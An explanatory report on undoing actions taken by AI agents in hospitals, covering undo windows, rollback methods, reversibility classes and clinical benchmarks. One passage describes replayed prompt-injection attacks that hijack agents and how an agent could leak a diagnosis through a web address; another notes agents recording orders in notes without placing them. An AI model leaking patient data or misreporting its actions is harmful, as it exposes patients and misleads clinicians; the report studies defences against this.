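# Undoing AI-initiated actions in healthcare: where it is feasible, what it costs and how to require it

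## What does it mean to undo something an AI has done in care?

Hospitals, clinics and insurers have long used software to advise their staff. A program might warn a doctor that two drugs interact, or estimate a patient's risk of kidney failure, and the doctor would then decide what to do. In the past few years, some have also let AI systems carry out tasks themselves, such as contacting a patient, placing an order or adjusting a pump. When one of these systems makes a mistake, the action may take effect before anyone has checked it, and staff then need to know whether they can undo it.

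An AI-initiated action is a change to a record, a process or a patient that an AI system makes without a person first approving that particular change. To undo one, someone has to notice the mistake, someone has to have the authority to reverse it, and there has to be a procedure that works in the time left. Together these make up an undo path, which fails if any part is missing. For example, a nurse who spots a wrong order at night has no undo path if they lack the authority to cancel it and have nobody to ring.

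### Recommending and acting

The older kind of software is called clinical decision support. According to Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, early systems applied if-then rules that experts wrote, and later ones combined scans, laboratory results and notes into a prediction or a risk score. Both only produce an output for a person to read. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through several steps, choosing software tools, reading the results and working out what to do next.

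Tools allow an AI model to act as well as advise. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pathology laboratory. A model with access to the laboratory's information system can look up a patient's earlier samples, but through the same kind of connection it can also order special stains or edit a report. The laboratory chooses which functions the model can use. It can also set up an approval gate, where a person must agree before a change goes into the medical record. In Ngo and colleagues' view, the potential harm grows in proportion to a tool's permissions.

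The same model may therefore only recommend actions in one hospital but carry them out in another. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that an agent that drafts a set of orders for a clinician to approve has a different level of agency from one that places them. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* makes a similar distinction between choosing among approved clinical calculators and writing orders, messaging patients or changing a treatment plan.

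Some systems already take actions. At Ochsner Health, a hospital group in Louisiana, agents go through primary care doctors' patient lists and contact patients about screening, blood tests and follow-up after discharge, as Chu, Shen and colleagues report in *Agentic AI in Dermatology* (2026). Closed-loop insulin systems, which *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* lists among the digital tools for managing insulin, measure a patient's glucose and adjust the pump without waiting for anyone. OpenAI is working with the insurer Cigna, the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health and others to test agents that navigate health record systems and insurers' websites to handle referrals and requests for prior approval of treatment, according to Landi in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (2026).

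It is harder to say how common this has become. In a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials by Imprivata, a digital security company, 28% of the organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing new uses (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). Imprivata has a commercial interest in the subject, and the reported figures do not separate agents that fetch information from agents that change something.

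A single programme can also move from recommending to acting without any change to its software. Utah's pilot for AI prescription renewals, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), is designed so that doctors check early requests before anything goes out and later ones only afterwards. The voice assistant that Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* is harder to classify. In a trial of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes, it helped patients adjust their long-acting insulin at home, and those who used it reached the optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* calls this autonomous insulin management, but patients still injected each new dose themselves and so in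 a sense approved it, though probably with little to check it against.

### Restoration, compensation and containment

Restoration means returning things to their state before the action. If an agent moves a patient's appointment from Tuesday to Friday, and the receptionist moves it back before the patient has heard about the change or anyone else has taken the Tuesday slot, the mistake has no remaining effect.

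Compensation is a second action that offsets the first but leaves some difference. Suppose the agent cancels a blood test and the laboratory throws the sample away. A nurse can draw blood again, but the patient has had a second needle stick and the result comes a day late. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, gives a milder example in which a cancellation message follows a mistaken notification, but the recipient has still read both.

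Containment limits in advance how much harm an action can do, for instance by letting an agent renew a month's supply of tablets but never a year's. It does not reverse anything, and hospitals need it most for actions that nobody can undo.

Restoration also has a deadline. The undo window is the time between an action and the moment after which nobody can restore the earlier state. The detection lag is the time between a mistaken action and the moment someone notices the mistake. Say that at noon an agent wrongly takes a patient off the next day's operating list. At four the hospital gives the slot to someone else, so the undo window is four hours. If the mistake comes to light only when the patient rings at six to ask when to arrive, the detection lag is six hours, and the best cancel function in the world is of no use. Staff can restore the earlier state only if

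*detection lag + time needed to carry out the reversal < undo window*

Lengthening the window by a minute therefore helps exactly as much as shortening the lag by a minute, but different people control the two. Scheduling and pharmacy rules largely set the window, while the lag depends on who checks and how often.

### A wrong order for potassium

An invented case shows how the chance to undo an action disappears in stages. A hospital's AI agent monitors laboratory results and places routine replacement orders. Mr Adams has a dangerously low level of potassium, a mineral that the heart needs to keep its rhythm. Because of a mix-up between two charts, the agent orders a two-hour potassium drip for Mrs Baker, in the next bed. Her potassium level is normal and her kidneys work poorly.

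The mistake can pass through three layers. It starts in the record, meaning the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to keep a patient's chart and place orders. It then enters the process by which people and machines turn an order into a treatment. Finally, it reaches the patient's body.

After one minute the order exists only in the record. A doctor with the right permission cancels it and places it for Mr Adams instead, and neither patient is harmed. This is restoration, except that an entry remains in the system's log.

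After forty minutes the pharmacy has prepared the dose and sent it to the ward in a bag labelled for Mrs Baker. The doctor still needs to cancel the order in the EHR, but that won't stop the delivery. Someone also has to ring the ward, and someone there has to find the bag before a nurse connects it. If they manage it, Mrs Baker is unaffected. The hospital has lost a bag of potassium and some staff time, and Mr Adams has waited forty minutes longer for his treatment. On a ward that keeps ready-mixed bags in a cupboard, this stage might last only a few minutes.

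Once the drip has run, the doctor should still mark the order as a mistake, but that doesn't remove the potassium from Mrs Baker's blood. Too much potassium can stop the heart. Doctors can give calcium to protect the heart and insulin with glucose to move potassium from the blood into the cells, and dialysis can remove it. These treatments are all compensation, and they bring monitoring, more needles and risks of their own. Insulin, for example, can push blood sugar too low. If her heart has already stopped, the treatments may come too late.

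When software engineers talk about undo, they often mean restoring a record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, distinguishes reverting a stored fact from undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback, and fewer can undo an outside effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequence as well as by the command, because reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out. On the ward, a cancelled potassium order does not show whether Mrs Baker received the potassium. A screen that shows only the cancellation can create what *Task-State Governance* calls a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

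### Overriding, stopping, reversing and repairing

When a hospital promises to keep an AI system under human control, it may mean any of four abilities that are easy to confuse.

Overriding means declining a suggestion before anything has happened, which patients do readily. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of a calculator that used AI to suggest mealtime insulin doses. Patients accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator. When a system acts by itself, there is no suggestion to decline, so figures like these are little help in predicting how well staff would reverse actions an agent had already taken.

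Stopping a system prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the ward switches the agent off while the trolley is on its way, the bag still arrives. Switching it off may even remove a safeguard, if the agent was due to order the blood test that would have revealed Mrs Baker's rising potassium. Stopping the drip halfway is worth doing because it keeps the second half of the dose out of her body, but it doesn't remove the first half.

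Reversing an action restores what that action changed, for example when the doctor cancels the order or the ward sends the bag back. Repairing its effects is more open-ended. For Mrs Baker, it would mean checking her heart, treating her, telling her what happened, and correcting any decision a colleague based on the false order. A doctor can remove a mistaken diagnosis from a chart in a minute and then spend weeks finding out who acted on it.

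### Severity is a separate question

How dangerous an action is doesn't determine how hard it is to undo. A flu jab reminder sent to the wrong phone number does almost no harm, but it can't be undone once the recipient has read it. The potassium order could have killed Mrs Baker, yet for the first minute a click or two would have removed it. Nobody could reverse the drip once it had finished, but in a patient with healthy kidneys the extra potassium would usually pass out in the urine and do no lasting harm.

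The command itself also gives little indication of whether its effects can be undone. Bettelheim recounts how, in 2024, a note-taking agent made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. Sending a summary is among the most routine things such a tool does. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into formal classes of reversibility in *Can You Undo It?* and point out that permission to use a tool does not show whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

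Not all proposals for governing medical agents take reversibility into account. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes sorting permissions by clinical risk and potential impact on the patient, so that low-risk work such as monitoring laboratory values can run automatically. Chu and colleagues classify tasks by both clinical risk and reversibility. They would begin with low-risk, reversible tasks, ask for closer oversight of tasks that are either risky or irreversible, and give agents little autonomy over tasks that are both, such as diagnosing and ordering medication.

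The additional axis is an improvement, since a scheme based on risk alone would require the same check for an order that staff can cancel for an hour and one that takes effect at once. But the potassium case suggests that ordering medication has no fixed place on the chart, because an order is reversible while it waits for a pharmacist but not if it goes straight to a pump that starts immediately. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that exact positions depend on local workflows, staffing and the capabilities of the EHR. This variation complicates any rule that lists the reversible actions by name.

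### Failing to act

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and less so as a nominal final review. That is plainly right for Mrs Baker. But checking takes time, and delay can also cause irreversible harm. While the staff deal with Mrs Baker, Mr Adams's low potassium goes untreated, and if it stops his heart, a later drip will not undo that. In a stroke, doctors can usually give clot-dissolving drugs only within the first few hours, so if an agent fails to flag a scan, the patient may miss the treatment altogether. Such an omission is not an AI-initiated action, because the system has changed nothing. It is also harder to notice, because it leaves no order to cancel and often no log entry.

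In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022) modelled the effect of letting software order common tests for children at triage, the first sorting of patients in an emergency department. Using data from 77,219 visits, they estimated that this could streamline care in 22.3% of cases, with test results arriving 165 minutes earlier on average for each child affected. The software did not order tests for real patients, so a working department might gain less. Most of these children would simply have a shorter wait, but for a child whose appendix is about to burst, nearly three hours could mean the difference between a simple operation and a serious infection. The most likely downside of letting the software act is that some other child has a blood test they did not need.

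## How is an undo path built into a software agent?

Developers have to build most of an undo path before the agent acts. If an agent changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg and the software has not kept the old figure, no later command can restore it. Developers can save the earlier state, delay the action, or pair it with another action that offsets it. Where none of these would work, they can require approval before the agent acts. Most of these methods are older than AI agents, and all of them rely on assumptions that hold better in a database than on a hospital ward.

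### Saving the earlier state

The simplest method is a snapshot, a copy that the software makes just before the agent changes something. To undo the change, someone writes the copy back. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The software has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the change already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
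- Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

An audit log, which lists who changed what and when, may contain the old dose. But it doesn't authorize anyone to correct the chart, and it doesn't notify a pharmacist who has already read the wrong dose.

Many health record systems already keep old versions of records. FHIR, the standard format through which programs read and write health records, includes commands for listing a record's changes and reading an earlier version. But HL7, the organisation that publishes the standard, makes these commands optional, so a developer has to check the server's published list of capabilities before relying on its history. According to Microsoft's *rest api capabilities*, a guide to its own FHIR service, staff can recover a deleted record by searching its history for the last version that held data and writing that version back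 under the same identifier. This fails if someone used the "hard delete" option, so an agent with permission to use that option can delete a record in a way that this method cannot reverse.

A copy can also be less complete than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented undo for a commit in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their files. It normally worked, but after a commit that completed a merge of two versions, it restored the files without the markers of the pending merge. They also closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved text. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. An agent that closes a half-finished request on an insurer's web form could therefore recover it in one browser and lose it in another.

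### When someone has edited the record since

Restoring a snapshot also erases any changes other people have made since it was saved. Suppose an agent saves a copy of Mrs Clark's medication list at nine and then wrongly adds warfarin, a blood thinner. At ten, a nurse learns that Mrs Clark takes ibuprofen from the supermarket and adds that too. If a pharmacist notices the warfarin at eleven and restores the nine o'clock copy, the ibuprofen entry is lost as well.

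If the pharmacist restores the nine o'clock copy, the warfarin disappears, but so does the ibuprofen. The list now matches its earlier state, so a test that compared the two would pass. But the next doctor won't know that Mrs Clark takes ibuprofen, which can harm her kidneys in combination with lisinopril.

Two procedures are safer. A guard restores the saved copy only if the list has not changed since the agent's edit. Here it would stop, and the pharmacist would have to sort out the list by hand. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only what the agent added. That would leave the desired list of metformin, lisinopril and ibuprofen. But if the nurse had changed the dose on the warfarin line, the merge would also have to stop for a person to decide.

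Waghmare and Sufi tried all three procedures on text files. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later edit in all eight tests that included one. The guard preserved the later edit every time, but never completed the undo. The merge undid the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but stopped in the four where they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. In Git, a command to go back one commit removed a colleague's later commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

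FHIR servers can apply a guard of this kind. Each saved version of a record has a number, and HAPI FHIR's *REST Operations*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source server, describes an update that applies only to a specified version. If the agent's mistake is version 4, the undo should specify version 4. If the nurse has since saved version 5, the server returns a conflict error and changes nothing. The server makes this check only if the developer requests it.

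Neither a merge nor a version check can detect whether one edit was a response to another. Suppose the ibuprofen had been on the list from the start, and the nurse saw the warfarin, removed the ibuprofen and told Mrs Clark to stop taking it, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A merge would remove the warfarin without finding a conflict and leave the ibuprofen off, although the reason for stopping it had gone. If the system stores each drug as a separate record, the version check on the warfarin would pass too. Someone still has to review what colleagues did between the mistake and its discovery.

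### Holding an action back

An agent can also prepare an action without releasing it. Many email programs do this by waiting a few seconds before sending a message, so the writer can cancel it. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that separates running an agent's steps from making their effects final. The system lets the agent work, freezes the list of what it has read and changed, checks whether it is safe to proceed, and then commits or abandons the changes. In the paper's example of a travel booking, the flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can recall the confirmation email, so it makes sense to send the email last.

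In a hospital, an agent's order might be held for ten minutes before going to the pharmacy. Cancelling it during this hold fully restores the earlier state, because nobody has acted on the order yet. The hold adds ten minutes to the undo window, which helps only if someone is likely to notice a mistake in that time. If the hospital usually finds such mistakes after six hours, the hold will catch almost none of them and still delay every correct order. A hold that lasts until a relevant event, such as a pharmacist's next check or the arrival of a blood result, would be more useful.

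A hold also works only if the action can wait and will still be right when it goes out. A patient with dangerously low potassium may not be able to wait ten minutes, and a dose based on the nine o'clock blood test may be wrong once the next result arrives. *Atomix* describes a similar problem with several agents working on one booking, where plans based on old information overwrite each other. The software should therefore check the facts again when it releases the action.

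### Compensating in reverse order

Some tasks involve several systems, and no single snapshot covers them all. In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a method for handling long transactions. The developer splits the task into steps and gives each one a compensating action. The software carries out the steps in order and keeps a log. If a step fails, the software uses the log to run the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

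The order in which an agent undoes its steps matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might reserve a bed at another hospital, book an ambulance to take the patient there, and then find that no specialist is available. It should cancel the ambulance before it releases the bed, or the ambulance might set off for a bed that another patient now occupies. One design, in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026), waits for each step to finish before starting the next, so the order is always known.

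*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the saga to AI agents. The software records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, it tries again, then looks for an alternative, and rolls everything back only if both fail. It looks for each compensating action in the developer's settings or the tool's description, and if neither has one, it uses a language model to find one.

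In the hardest of their tests, an agent has to book flights for three people one at a time, and the third booking always fails. The agent should then cancel the first two. RAC did this in two runs out of three. SagaLLM, an earlier system that uses a language model to plan the task and its compensations, did it in one, although Perera and colleagues had to repair its code before they could test it. Ordinary agents failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the agents had only two bookings to cancel, and a hospital would want much greater reliability.

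If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it also assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. That assumption would be dangerous in medicine, where the lack of a compensating action often means that the original action can't be reversed, as with an injection. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a safer default, treating any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

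The software may also be unable to determine whether a step happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains why an error message does not prove that an action failed. For example, the connection might drop just after the pharmacy has received an order, and if the agent tries again, the patient may have two orders. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews the standard remedy of giving each request a permanent identity so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. The pharmacy's system has to do the recognising, so the agent's own log isn't enough. But after a restart, a language model may write a slightly different version of the same request, as *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) notes, and a system that looks for exact repeats would miss it.

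Compensation is also a new action, which needs its own permission and can itself fail. An agent that may book an ambulance with an outside company might have no right to cancel it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* sensibly proposes attaching the compensating action to the original permission, so that an agent working across organisations is always allowed to do both. If several agents act at once, they may also have to coordinate their reversals, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

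A more capable agent would still face these limits. When a user changes their instructions halfway through a task, the software in *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and keeps the work before that point. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting again from scratch while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. But it follows directly from the paper's definitions that if the agent has already done something irreversible that conflicts with the new instructions, no plan can satisfy them in full. A hospital that wants more reversible agents should therefore change the tools, for example by adding a cancel command or moving irreversible steps to the end.

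### Five classes of reversibility

Before choosing among these methods, a hospital needs to know which actions each one can cover. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The hospital examples in this table are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Reading a blood result |
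| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone | Editing a draft note that nobody else has opened |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Booking an outside scan that has a cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Locking a nurse out of the record system |
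| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | Emailing a diagnosis to the wrong person |

An action with several effects belongs to the highest class that applies to any of them. The same tool can fall into different classes depending on what the agent asks it to do. Any change to a physical state is at least R3, so an order that starts a drug pump could never be R1.

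Researchers disagree about how to classify some actions. Zhai and colleagues, who use a similar four-class scheme, count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4. For medical information, R4 seems right because a correction doesn't make the recipient forget the diagnosis.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% were irreversible (R4) and only 15% restorable (R1). These are draft ratings that the researchers made with AI help. They cover general tools for things like payments, code and web browsing, so the proportions in a hospital could be quite different.

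The ratings are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and gave 148 of them a class. Only 75 of those matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six lower. The disagreement was greatest for the tools that the draft called restorable (R1), the class in which an agent may make changes without asking. Sufi kept just one of these 31 tools in R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi was approving an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings, and no independent reviewer took part.

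### Gates that depend on what the agent has read

An action that looks harmless by itself can be irreversible in context. Opening a web page normally changes nothing, but an agent that has just read a patient's chart could include the diagnosis in the web address and so send it to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore tracks the session. Once the agent has read data, any action that could send data out moves to R4 and needs approval, unless every destination is on an approved list.

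They tested this guard by replaying 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. Of these runs, 949 contained planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and the researchers could link it to a particular action in 29. The guard would have paused all 29. A simpler rule that requires confirmation before every change would have paused 18, and a rule based on severity would have paused nine. The guard did better than the simpler rule only because it treated web visits as possible leaks. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reading, the guard also paused 18.

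In the other 1,209 runs, which were benign, the guard would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. That is only nine more than under the simpler rule, so tracking what the agent had read added very little to the burden. Still, only 119 of the 770 benign runs in which the agent originally succeeded would have finished without a request under the guard. The severity rule would have triggered 1,087 requests but missed most of the attacks. A drawback of approval gates is that staff may not read so many requests carefully.

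A hospital agent reads patient data before almost every action, so the guard would interrupt nearly every order unless the hospital put its own pharmacy and laboratory on the approved list. With them on the list, the guard would mostly catch data leaving the hospital, but it would not catch an order for the wrong dose sent to the right pharmacy.

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge the limits of their study. All the recorded runs came from one early-2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody answered the approval requests, so the replay can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions, or how the agent would have continued after a refusal. The researchers chose their recovery tests to probe particular claims, and did not test simultaneous edits, crashes or live systems. Their software checks that someone has saved a copy, but does not make or restore one. They don't claim that the ratings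 are accurate or that the scheme reduces harm. They conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone, and their own failed restorations support that.

An agent might instead learn from experience which actions it can reverse. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) tested this in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent estimates its chance of returning to its earlier state within a fixed number of steps, and receives a smaller reward for actions that are hard to reverse. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also returns the agent to its previous state. In a simple cliff-walking game, this method cut falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average score by 55%. Most of the improvement came from the rollback, which would not transfer to a hospital because it works by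 resetting a simulated world. The estimate of reversibility might transfer, but an agent would have to learn it in simulation or from past records, since learning it on patients would mean taking irreversible actions to find out which ones they were.

### Do clinical benchmarks test undo?

Few researchers who build agents have worked on undo. Rollback was the rarest of the ten capabilities that *Always-On Agents* looked for in the works it surveyed. By comparison, 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. No work from before 2025 offered rollback, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone wrong, or what it cost. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, as its authors acknowledge, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

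MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark, can't test undo because it doesn't save the orders an agent would need to reverse. It sets agents 300 physician-written tasks, using a FHIR server with the records of about 100 patients. When an agent places an order, the benchmark checks that the request is in a readable format and reports success, but never passes it to the server. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers' explanation that the server takes around 90 seconds to start, so resetting it after every change would be slow. In that paper's 1,000 runs, agents sent 189 requests for services such as referrals, but the server held none of them afterwards. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to study error detection, also notes that the server saves no changes.

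The false report of success also gives an agent no reason to check what really happened, and any reversal has to start with that check. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses on the real server. One created the order and the other returned an error. Some of their agents had used the wrong address, and the benchmark had reported that the order went through.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 long tasks based on real consultations, and its server stores the orders they place. Of the 14 tools available, nine search the record, four create new entries and one writes a file, but none updates, cancels or deletes an entry. An agent that notices its own wrong prescription can only add another entry, and the testers discard the whole server after each task. Liu and colleagues also found that when the two best models failed to carry out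 an action, it was usually because they had described an order in their notes without placing it. The same mistake would be dangerous in an undo, because the chart would show that the agent had cancelled a drug while the order was still active.

Two other benchmarks, as described, also don't score an agent on taking back an order. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) has 18,000 tasks, but gives agents tools that can only read data. FHIR-AgentEval, which Bellibatlu and colleagues describe, does carry out agents' changes, but the testers, not the agents, reset the server, and the repeated runs measured whether agents completed their tasks.

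A basic undo test would not be hard to build. PhysicianBench could add a cancel tool, plant a wrong order in the record, and have a simulated nurse edit the chart before the agent finds the mistake. The test would then check that the wrong order was gone and the nurse's edit was still there.

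## Can a wrong order or chart entry be taken back?

Staff can often cancel a wrong hospital order completely if they act within minutes, but the chance shrinks as pharmacists, nurses and laboratory staff start carrying it out. A wrong entry in a patient's chart may do no harm for months, and a doctor can mark it as a mistake at any time. But colleagues may already have copied it into other notes, put it on a bill or sent it to another clinic, and correcting the original doesn't correct the copies.

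### From the order screen to the patient

Suppose an agent orders the antibiotic vancomycin for the wrong patient, as a drip every 12 hours for a week. It also orders a blood test for the next morning to check the patient's kidneys, which vancomycin can damage. Each order passes through four stages.

| Stage | What has happened | Who can still stop it | What a cancellation leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
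| Placed | The orders are in the record, and nobody has acted on them | The doctor, or anyone else with permission to cancel | An entry in the log |
| Verified | A pharmacist has approved the drug, and the blood test is on a nurse's task list | The doctor, the pharmacist or the nurse | Some lost staff time |
| Prepared | The pharmacy has mixed the first bag, and the nurse has drawn the blood | Someone who can reach the bag or the sample tube | A wasted dose, and a needle stick for nothing |
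| Carried out | The first drip has run, and the laboratory has reported a result | Nobody, for that dose or test, though staff can stop later doses | The drug in the patient's body, and a result that someone may act on |

Once an order has reached the pharmacy's or laboratory's own computer system, the doctor can't cancel it alone. In HL7's *CodeSystem*, a list of codes that hospital systems use to exchange orders, a cancellation is only a request, and the reply may be "canceled as requested" or "unable to cancel". Until the reply arrives, the pharmacy may still be preparing the drug. An agent should wait for the reply before reporting that the order is canceled, and alert a person if the request is refused.

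HL7 also distinguishes cancelling, which applies only to the present action, from discontinuing, which covers all later ones too. If someone cancels only the first of 14 vancomycin doses, the other 13 may still go ahead. A nurse or doctor who suspects a mistake can ask for a hold, and release the order later if it turns out to be right. Staff can also replace one order with another, but HL7 leaves each site to decide whether and when they can do so, so a correction that is possible in one hospital may be too late in another.

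A blood sample drawn for a wrong order can sometimes still be used. If the laboratory receives the wrong type of sample for a test, it can use an HL7 code to recommend another test that suits the sample. The doctor can accept the suggestion or choose something else. This might spare the patient a second blood draw if the agent chose the wrong test, but not if it chose the wrong patient.

Pharmacists, doctors and nurses may all be able to catch a wrong order. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 American studies that used software to search for orders entered for the wrong patient. In one study, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken medication orders the researchers identified. In another, doctors said they usually noticed a wrong order when they looked at it again after signing. Nurses caught some because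 the order didn't fit the patient's condition, or because a task they expected was missing from their list. One clinician described relying on the pharmacist to catch mistakes in orders placed in a hurry. A hospital that lets agents place orders without approval may come to rely on the pharmacist in the same way.

### What quick cancellations reveal

Hospitals can search the EHR's log to estimate how often staff take back a wrong order. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, called retract-and-reorder. If a doctor cancels an order soon after placing it and then places a slightly different one, the first was probably a mistake, and the difference shows what kind. A new order for another patient suggests that the doctor had the wrong chart open. A new order for the same patient at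 a tenth of the dose suggests a misplaced decimal point.

The established version of the measure counts an order as wrong-patient if the clinician who placed it cancels it within 10 minutes and places it for another patient within the next 10. For newer measures of wrong doses, frequencies and routes, Spector and colleagues start with limits of 30 minutes for the cancellation and 10 for the new order.

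In 2018, clinicians in one hospital system placed 21,401,986 orders and retracted 385,965 (1.8%) of them within 30 minutes. That is more than 1,000 retractions a day. Medications made up a quarter of the orders but two thirds of the retractions. Clinicians retracted 4.7% of medication orders, compared with 0.8% of other orders.

Not all of these were mistakes, so the 1.8% is not an error rate. In 112,114 cases (29.0%), the clinician placed the order again with a changed detail, such as the dose, though the paper's separate counts for medications and other orders add up to about 4,000 fewer. In another 11,537 (3.0%), the clinician placed the order again for a different patient. The other 262,314 (68.0%) are a mix of orders that the clinician replaced with a different drug or test, mistakes that needed no replacement, and cancellations for ordinary reasons.

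To check the inference, the researchers phone clinicians within six hours and ask open questions about what happened. Two other clinicians then judge independently whether the original order was a mistake. For changes in how often a patient should take a drug, they confirmed a mistake in 130 of 151 cases (86%). False alarms include a switch between two equally suitable options and a change after a new blood result. According to Garrod and colleagues, the wrong-patient measure is right about 76% of the time. A quick cancellation without a new order is weaker evidence of a mistake. In an older study they describe, 66% of medication orders that clinicians stopped within 45 minutes were inappropriate, as were 55% of those stopped within two hours.

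Spector and colleagues looked at cancellations up to 12 hours after the order and found that more than half came in the first 30 minutes. Clinicians evidently cancel orders often, and mostly early, while there is still a good chance of stopping them before they reach the patient. But the method can't show what share of wrong orders clinicians catch, because it finds only those that someone corrected in time. A low count could mean that clinicians make few mistakes or that they notice few of them. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 944 wrong-patient events in 3,414,770 ordering sessions at a children's hospital system in the south-eastern United States. That rate was well below those in other studies, and they could not explain why.

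### Would the method find an AI's mistakes?

As it stands, the method would probably miss most wrong orders from an AI agent. Spector and colleagues exclude computer-generated orders and count a cancellation only if the clinician who placed the order makes it. If an agent orders vancomycin under its own account and a pharmacist cancels it, the case fails both conditions. If the agent uses a doctor's account and the same doctor corrects the order, the case might count, but as the doctor's mistake. A hospital's count of retract-and-reorder events could therefore fall after it introduces an ordering agent, simply because people are placing fewer orders.

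Staff may not catch an agent's mistakes as quickly as they catch their own. In interviews soon after wrong-patient orders, clinicians blamed an interruption in 80.6% of cases and a click on a neighbouring name in only 10.6%. An interrupted doctor still remembers which patient they meant, and may need only a second look at the screen to notice the mistake. When an agent places the order, nobody has that memory. The agent could check its own work, but if it has mixed up two charts, it may check the order against the wrong one again. The finding that most cancellations come within 30 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long a hospital should hold an agent's orders.

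Garrod and colleagues' review describes a different method that would suit agents better. Some record systems let staff "void" an order, which stops it and marks it as a mistake. Researchers can then search for voided orders, whoever placed or cancelled them. Across three studies, between 70% and 93% of voided medication orders were real ordering errors. The reasons staff gave were less reliable, and in one study "wrong patient" was accurate only about half the time. In another study, the median time from placing an order to voiding it was about 23 minutes.

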